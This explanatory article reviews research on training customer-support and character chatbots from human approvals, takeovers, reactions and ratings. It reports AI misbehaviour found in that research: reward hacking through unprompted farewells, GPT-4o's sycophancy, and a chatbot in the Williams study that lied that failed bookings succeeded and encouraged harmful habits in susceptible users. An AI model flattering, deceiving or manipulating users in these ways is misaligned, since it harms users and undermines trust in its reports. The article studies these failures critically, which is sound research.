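Some products send every reply to a worker for approval before the customer sees it. In ASAPP's *Approver Mode*, the worker can accept the reply, edit it, transfer the customer to a person or end the review. The company uses the edits mainly to match a client's tone and style. Workers can also give reasons for their decisions, according to its *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* page. By default, the software approves a reply automatically if the worker does nothing for 30 seconds. A developer who uses logs of these decisions should separate the automatic approvals from the workers' own, since the worker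 may never have read the reply.

Having people approve everything can catch mistakes early and produces many labels, but it needs their constant attention. T-Tech reduces this need with a critic. The system carries out an important action only when the critic's score is above a threshold, and hands the rest to a worker. In a live test, the system completed 45% of sessions without a worker. Average working time per customer was 139 seconds, 39% less than the 227 seconds for fully human service, and the quality of resolutions did not differ significantly. A version of the system also cut working time by 16% compared with T-Tech's existing scripted chatbot.

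Most of the remaining difficulty was in conversation. In the earlier stage, when workers checked important actions, they accepted 87% of the system's button clicks but only 51% of its messages to customers.

Replies that look better may not reduce human work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), a later T-Tech project, trained one version of a support system to follow the style and content of workers' standard answers. A judge model rated this version's replies above the final system's in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in live use, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a worker, compared with 84.4% for the final system. Airbnb's increase in helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that its customers would need fewer human interventions.

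In a larger test, the final T-Tech system closed 80.8% of conversations without a worker, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which can indicate that a closed conversation left a problem unsolved, also fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

### When a worker takes over an upset customer

Other systems talk to customers directly, and a worker takes over only when something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day experiment with this arrangement at Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 support workers to supervise an AI system on simple requests while handling the harder ones themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the system. The study covered 680,676 chats, of which the AI system handled 11,069.

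Software monitored the AI's chats and called in the worker if the AI couldn't handle a request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. The researchers matched each AI chat with a similar one handled entirely by a person.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Customers returning within seven days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
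| Software called a worker for a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called a worker for an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat after a technical failure, though it took longer. They were much less successful when the software called them in because a customer was upset. In those chats, they also put in less effort than after other takeovers, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions. Their messages had about the same level of empathy in all three groups, as scored by a language model.

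Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they couldn't save. The software usually brought workers in late, after frustration had built up. Those who took over on their own initiative did so earlier and put in about as much effort as workers dealing with technical problems.

The ratings don't measure the effect of the takeover alone. Upset customers would probably have rated a human worker poorly too, and matching on chat, customer and worker characteristics can't fully account for a mood that developed during the conversation. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba paid workers by volume for simple chats but included a quality bonus for harder ones. But the same pay scheme applied to all three kinds of takeover, so it doesn't easily explain why workers tried less hard with upset customers.

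### Takeover logs as training data

Each takeover contains a failed AI conversation followed by a human's attempt to fix it, so takeovers could be an inexpensive source of corrections. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on them, but their findings suggest several ways that doing so could go wrong.

If a company trained a system with supervised fine-tuning on everything workers wrote after taking over, the system could learn to ask and offer less when a customer is upset. Using the worker's reply and the one it replaced as a preference pair might not help, because the worker's reply isn't necessarily better.

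The software may also mark the wrong reply as the bad one. Suppose the system confuses the customer's outward and return flights in its second message, and a worker takes over when the customer loses patience after the fifth. A pair built at that point would label the fifth reply as rejected, though it might be a good apology, and would not correct the original mistake. Takeovers for technical problems usually happen earlier, so they should be easier to trace to their cause.

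Chats without a takeover aren't reliable examples of good service either. Customers rated them 0.86 points lower than comparable human chats, even though customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem after either kind. Wang and colleagues think the AI's communication style was probably responsible. Labelling every chat without a takeover "good" would train the system to keep that style.

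Even a diligent worker's reply can be a poor training target if it depends on information the system can't see. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from workers' replies against T-Tech's knowledge base and the records available to its AI system. They could fully verify 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims or questions. About half the unresolved claims involved missing or incomplete customer records.

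Rewriting the replies to remove unsupported claims did not make them good targets for imitation. A model trained on the rewritten versions addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on selected examples from GPT-5.5. Stoianov and colleagues therefore used workers' replies only as a checklist in reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward is:

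reward = p · (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the system's claims that its own evidence supports, and c is roughly the share of the worker's verified claims that the system covered. A reply with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 scores 0.585, higher than the 0.5 for a reply that covers everything the worker said but has evidence for only half of its own claims. The system can therefore learn what a useful answer should contain without being rewarded for repeating facts that only the worker could see.

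When a worker takes over a chat with an upset customer, a company could record why. After the chat ends, it could ask someone to find the first bad reply and write a better one. This would take more work than using the log unchanged, but the person writing the correction wouldn't have an angry customer waiting.

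## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen rounds of retraining and one that overfitted

Meta lets people on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp create and share chatbot characters, such as a cartoon pirate. There is no reference for what a character should say, as there are fare rules for a support worker's replies, and Meta judges the characters' replies largely by how much people chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight after it. Version 12 (V12) got the highest reward-model score on users' conversations of any release, yet people sent it fewer messages than they had sent the previous version.

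### One round of retraining

1. **Sample conversations.** Software removes chats that fail privacy or safety checks, thins out near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of characters, languages and topics.
2. **Collect judgements.** Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then rank two alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and write corrections for poor replies. In some sessions they chat with the character themselves and mildly challenge it to break its instructions.
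3. **Train reward models.** One model scores each reply separately, while another reads both replies and picks the better one. Only the first supplies the reward in training, but the researchers use both to evaluate new versions.
4. **Retrain the chatbot.** Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B. Supervised fine-tuning includes replies to recent user messages, each the highest-scoring of several candidates. A small dose of DPO fixes urgent safety and style problems, and reinforcement learning then raises the reward.
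5. **Run a live test.** For seven days, typically 10% of users get the new version and another 10% get the current one.

Users of the public product mostly contribute contexts, and the main reward comes from the annotators, who judge replies to those contexts. Reinforcement learning improves only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so unlike ACT, it doesn't simulate how the conversation would continue.

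### Two measures of engagement

*Engagement breadth* is the share of days in the test on which the average user chatted. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of chatting, such as total messages sent, among users who chatted at all.

Suppose a seven-day test has four users. One chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 10, and two never chat. Breadth is 8 active days out of 28, or 29%, and depth is 80 messages divided by the two people who chatted, or 40. If the second user had never chatted, breadth would fall to 25% but depth would rise to 70. A version can therefore raise depth by driving away people who chat only a little, so a gain in depth means more when breadth hasn't fallen.

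The table shows how each release changed both measures, along with two *win rates*. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranked the new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
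| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements, but only six rose on both measures. V8's breadth fell slightly, and neither of its changes on the two measures was statistically significant.

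Retraining doesn't account for all the gains. V9 let users request pictures, and the researchers attribute a 1.7% gain in breadth, V9's whole gain, to this feature. In V10, the model began sending pictures unprompted, which the researchers call the main reason for that version's increase.

The characters also got better at following their creators' instructions. Violations fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, according to a language model that judged test chats. Most of this improvement came before the public launch (V7 was already at 7.5%), so annotators contributed more to it than the public did. On a broader set of tests, violations fell only from about 27% to 16% over the whole project.

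Some other abilities declined. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.0%, V7 66.6% and V14 55.8%. This drop matters little for a character chatbot, but it would matter more to a company that wants one model for both chat and work.

### Version 12

V12 overfitted to a reward model, a failure researchers also call overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while people's actual opinion of the replies improves at first and then often gets worse.

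This happens because the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. Suppose a user tells the pirate about a bad day. One reply asks what happened, and people would rate it 0.8 out of 1. Another begins "OMG, mind blown!" and people would rate it 0.4, but the reward model gives it 0.9 because annotators often preferred lively replies in its training data. Reinforcement learning will make the chatbot more likely to write the second reply. The more strongly it optimizes for the reward model's score, the more the chatbot writes replies unlike any the annotators compared, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for those replies.

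A version that had learned to write better replies in general should win on both sets of conversations. V12 won easily on users' conversations, the kind it had been optimised for, and lost to its predecessor on internal ones. The 27-point gap suggests that it had learned something specific to those conversations or to the reward model's opinion of them. (One caption implies that the two win rates come from separate reward models, one for each kind of conversation, but the argument would be much the same.)

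The gap could have a cause other than overfitting. Internal testers deliberately challenge the characters, so a version could get better at ordinary chats and worse at theirs. But then users should have liked V12, and in the live test breadth stayed flat while depth fell. The fall was only just statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The lack of any gain is stronger evidence of overfitting, because V12 had the highest score on users' conversations.

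The second reward model didn't detect the problem. It preferred V12 in 66.8% of comparisons on users' conversations, probably because it was trained on the same annotations.

It is less clear why people disliked V12. Nie and colleagues partly blame heavy emoji use, which they say spiked in V11 and V12. But their detailed results show emoji in 15.9% of V11's replies and 16.7% of V12's, down from 20.2% in V10.

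After V12, the researchers set a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%, though elsewhere they put the limit at 70%. The results support the 65% limit only weakly, because V11 and V14 also exceeded it on users' conversations and were two of the three most successful releases. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly, since the next largest was 11 points, for V14, and all the others were below 6. But only one of the eight releases failed, so many rules would have singled it out in hindsight.

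Further rounds of retraining can reduce overfitting but don't remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they always knew the "true" score. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the true ones shrank each round but never closed, and improvement slowed after about three rounds. A badly overfitted chatbot rarely recovered when the next round continued training from it. Restarting from the same early checkpoint each time was safer. Meta starts each version from Llama 3.1, which may be one reason V13 could raise depth by 19.4% right after a failure.

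### How quickly reward models age

Meta's reward models were much worse at predicting preferences collected after their training. The table shows how often reward models from late 2024 agreed with annotators who had themselves chatted with the characters. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
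|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on data from October. The models did better when annotators judged recorded conversations instead of their own, scoring 72–74% on the newest batch they had trained on and 56–62% on later ones. Old data remained useful, as at Airbnb, and the December model did about as well on earlier batches as its predecessors. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by training the reward model on preferences from every round.

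Several things may change between batches, including the chatbot's replies, the popular characters and the annotators' questions. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines nearly constant, so changes to the instructions probably explain little of the drop.

These results make a high win rate less reassuring, because it depends on the reward model's scores for replies from a version newer than its training data, where it did worst. A developer who skips a few rounds of annotation to save money may still see high win rates, but they will be less reliable with each round skipped.

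### Safeguards in the data

No character may supply more than 3% of the sampled conversations, and at least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. Stratified sampling, which draws a set share from each group, keeps the mix of languages, regions and users' goals close to that of real use or to a chosen target. The drawback of the character cap is that fans of a hugely popular character have less influence on training than their numbers would suggest.

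**Choosing difficult conversations.** The researchers used to look for the model's weaknesses by selecting the contexts with the lowest average reward. This selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats, because the reward model gave long conversations lower scores regardless of quality. The researchers now choose contexts for which the model's candidate replies get widely differing scores.

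If annotators prefer longer replies, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The researchers therefore drop preference pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emoji. They also compare chosen and rejected replies for stock phrases and formatting, and repeat the checks after each stage of training.

Removing all emoji from replies before the reward model scores them doesn't necessarily keep the chatbot from using more. In one experiment that did this, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Those messages therefore need to be cleaned too.

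The conversations used to calculate win rates never appear in training. Having several people label each example also helps when testing reward models. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences from three annotators. On labels from one randomly chosen annotator, its accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On examples where all three agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training on single, sometimes conflicting labels worked about as well as training only on unanimous ones, so for a company with a small budget, extra labels are more useful in the test set.

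**Fresh conversations.** The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on contexts from chats with the latest version and one on contexts from chats with older versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent contexts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. They report a live comparison for only this safeguard of the five, and the gain is large enough to justify collecting new conversations each round.

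### Continuing, reacting and saying goodbye

Meta also had millions of free signals from its users. The researchers trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, react with a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They kept only the predictions for replying and thumbs-up, and used them only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning, because they considered these signals too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

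One problem is timing. Users often ignore a helpful clarifying question and press thumbs-up on the answer that follows, so the predictor learns to prefer long answers to questions. ACT tried to teach models the opposite lesson. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor rewards flattery. (OpenAI met a related problem when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs ratings in 2025.)

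Some activities attract more reactions than others, so a predictor can score well by recognising that a chat is romantic role-play or a request for a picture, without learning much about the reply. It can also rely too heavily on how happy the user was in earlier turns.

Han and colleagues made a signal like this part of the reward, training versions of Meta's general chatbot to attract heart reactions alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Giving hearts a moderate weight increased them by 9.7% in a live test, and a heavier weight increased them by 28%. The heavier weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate one.

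Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and after training their share of the chatbot's messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell after every message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase in hearts amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages, while the same training added about 2,000 messages with "bye".

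### Chai: longer chats and returning users

A reward for continuing the conversation has nearly the opposite effect. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested this on Chai, an app where people talk to characters, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They labelled each reply by what the user did next and trained a reward model on these labels. They then used the reward model to choose the best of four candidate replies from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, without changing GPT-J's weights.

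They compared three labels over 30 days, testing each on a separate group of new users. The gains below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| A reply counts as good if | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another try | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first label lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest users. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so the first label was clearly worse there than the other two, but the combined label's lead over the second is uncertain. One likely reason for the first label's poor result is that people stop chatting for many reasons, such as going to bed, whereas asking for another try is a direct complaint about a reply.

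Avoiding bad replies also worked better than seeking excellent ones. Chai's users gave four stars out of four to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Chai used far simpler technology than Meta does now, but its test ran for over four times as long as Meta's. Chai's results suggest Meta might have learned more from users' requests for another reply than from whether they continued chatting.

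### BlenderBot: replies that provoke an answer

A user can also keep talking because the chatbot has annoyed them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied this with 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot's public site. They trained a separate classifier on each of several signals and used each classifier to pick the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers then compared the new replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies from each version for bad behaviour.

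| Signal | People preferred new / original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replied with at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replied joyfully with at least 5 words | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimising for any reply from the user made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Long user replies were a more useful signal, but still led the chatbot to be unfriendly, perhaps because angry users can write a lot. Training on the joyful signal halved the chatbot's controversial replies, and the resulting chatbot won more comparisons than it lost.

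The joyful signal also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as an injustice the user wants to talk about. A character that always tries to cheer people up would score well on this measure but respond poorly to someone who is grieving.

### Does more chatting help the user?

Meta says its characters are meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the live tests measured only how often and how much people chatted. Using those measures is defensible because people choose their own entertainment, and someone who keeps returning to a character presumably gets something out of it, which annotators can't easily judge for them. Meta also applies separate safety checks, so engagement isn't the only condition for release.

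The seven-day tests are a weak point in this defence, because part of each gain in depth may come from novelty, which a one-week test can't detect. If each gain lasted and built on the one before, the eight releases together would have raised depth by about 74%.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how such appeal changed over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta's characters are built on, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

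Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked with the colder versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A rising number of messages could come from people like this as well as from people enjoying themselves.

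The trial changed the chatbot's warmth and did not train it to maximise engagement. Participants had to follow a schedule, so the trial can't show who would have come back by choice. But annotators who rank two replies by how engaging they are make the same kind of first-impression judgement that faded in the trial.

The harm may be much greater for a few users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These are correlations in an unrepresentative group, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages.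 But a reward for continued conversation would favour both kinds of reply whether or not they caused people to stay longer.

Among less extreme users, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being later, through less contact with other people. The study did not assign people to use chatbots, so loneliness may also have led some users to chat more.

Chai's 30-day test and the four-week trial show that longer measurements are practical. Meta could keep a small group of users on an older version for several months and ask both groups about their mood and how often they see friends. The answers would need careful interpretation because people who had stopped using the app would be the least likely to reply.

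## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Meta's researchers kept thumbs ratings out of reinforcement learning for their characters because they considered the ratings too easy to exploit. OpenAI trained on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It started withdrawing the new version three days after the rollout finished because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because the users who tried the update in advance had liked it.

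### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains each update with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats) and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

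The update did well on offline tests, which score replies to fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. Some of the employees who try out each model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning candidate HH, and people who got it in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers never explicitly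 flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the interviews suggest the company had a clearer warning than it described.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the update's flattery, because OpenAI judged the results by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which a flattering chatbot can raise. The update, known as HH, passed because the people who tried it liked it. Meta's V12, which overfitted to its reward model, failed its live test because people chatted less with it.

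The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Such flattery broke OpenAI's published guidelines, which, as Fortune pointed out, state that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

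The late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Reverting to an even earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update, HH, was in general use for only a few days, and the troubling conversations continued through the spring and summer, so HH can't explain most of them.

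### What OpenAI only suspected

OpenAI worded its claims about the ratings more cautiously than its claims about the tests.

| Claim in the 2 May post | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| Offline and A/B results looked good, and no launch test covered sycophancy | As a fact |
| Several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, caused the problem in combination | An "early assessment" |
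| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges users had liked. OpenAI could check this by retraining the update without the ratings reward and changing nothing else, but neither of its posts reports such a test. The ratings are therefore a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

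### How approval can outrank accuracy

A thumbs-up, like a customer's thanks, records approval at that moment, often before the person has found out whether the reply was true. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with an unrealistic sales forecast. One reply points out the problem and the other praises the plan. The primary reward gives the critical reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second reward, which predicts the chance of a thumbs-up, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total is:

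reward = (1 − w) · primary reward + w · ratings reward

| Weight on ratings (w) | Critical reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The ranking reverses when w passes about 0.29. Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight to users' approval would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would put the flattering reply first. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in April, though its real rewards are surely more complicated.

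Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference, so a modest change in the weights can produce a very different chatbot. With β = 0.02 in the penalised objective behind DPO, training with a weight of 0.2 multiplies the probability of the critical reply relative to the flattering one by 20. With a weight of 0.4, training instead multiplies the probability of the flattering reply relative to the critical one by 55.

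### Changing only the weight on hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is closer to the test OpenAI didn't report. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No hearts reward | Moderate | Heavy |
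|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%) because hearts are rare, at about 1,000 per million prompts. The heavy version's gain is much clearer.

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims more often, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of the kind of sycophancy seen in GPT-4o. But they found that their hearts model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. Giving more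 weight to a reward like that doesn't improve accuracy, and it leaves less weight for rewards that improve it.

The unnecessary farewells are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the job better. Han and colleagues recommend limiting it by trying different weights, and report visible reward hacking only in the heavy version. But by their figures, the moderate version got over 60% of the heavy version's extra farewells and only about a third of its extra hearts, so lowering the weight reduced the benefit more than the side effect.

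The researchers also tried using a safety classifier to remove examples that taught the hearts model to mark down justified refusals, but this barely reduced the bias. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, yet the rate of unsafe replies still rose slightly. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which should prevent a mid-conversation farewell from earning a reward.

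### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users approve of replies that harm them. They used simulated users, since trying this on real people would have been unethical as well as expensive. Training went in rounds:

1. The chatbot, at first an ordinary safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks with simulated users.
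2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software counts the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on these flags, and the next round begins with new conversations.

In one of the four settings, users ask the chatbot to help book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give low ratings when the chatbot admits the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of their plans, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

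Everyone in that setting was equally easy to fool. In another setting, people with problems such as gambling or smoking came to the chatbot for support, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a small group can have this effect because a chatbot that can tell these users from others can learn the best-rated reply for each group, however small. If it gave everyone the same reply, encouraging the habit would raise its average rating only if susceptible users' ratings rose, on average, by more than 49 times as much as other users' ratings fell.

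Susceptible users were easy to identify at first because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues, with susceptible users making up half the population. The chatbot learned the pattern even faster when the only difference between the groups was whether they liked red or blue. When all users started with identical messages, it had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

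Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its reply. But ChatGPT's memory can give the model plenty of information about the user who rates it.

The experiment shows that targeting can develop, but not how often it would in a real product. The booking tool failed every time, and every conversation got a detailed score, whereas real users rate few replies. The main model was small and is now old, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour. Still, if a company collected millions of ratings, any 2% of its users would supply many thousands of them, provided they rated as often as everyone else.

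### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it scored better on standard safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem was solved.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the positive examples. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in a fourth version used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. The filter missed much of this, even though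 it had been told that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

In the support setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to encourage bad habits from borderline examples that the filter had classified as harmless.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user rewarded harmful replies. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. A test that doesn't include the cues identifying susceptible users will probably never trigger the harmful replies. GPT-4o's sycophancy was easier to spot because the chatbot flattered people who disliked flattery and complained publicly.

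### The case for using ratings

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the product's users. Annotators follow the developer's guidelines and may care about different things than users do. At the time of the April update, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each sent ten messages a week and users rated one reply in a thousand, they would supply five million ratings a week, far more than a company could afford to buy.

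A reward model can learn nearly as well from ratings of single replies as from preference pairs. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one randomly chosen reply from each and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs.

To check the hearts model's forecasts, the researchers had it score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to attract hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts seen in live tests. A company could use such a model to screen out versions that people will dislike, but it would need other checks too, since HH would probably have passed this one easily.

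Han and colleagues also argue that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction, because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. One extra heart for every ten replies was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, but hearts are so rare that this would be an enormous increase. By the same estimate, the heavy version's extra hearts would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, and only if giving hearts caused people to stay. More likely, people who already enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and keep using it.

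Thumbs-down ratings are probably more useful than thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI notes that they usually mean something went wrong, and a company can have people review those replies without training the model to avoid everything that annoys users. The reviewers could then separate real mistakes from unwelcome truths and dishonest ratings.

### Ratings after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it didn't promise to stop training on ratings.

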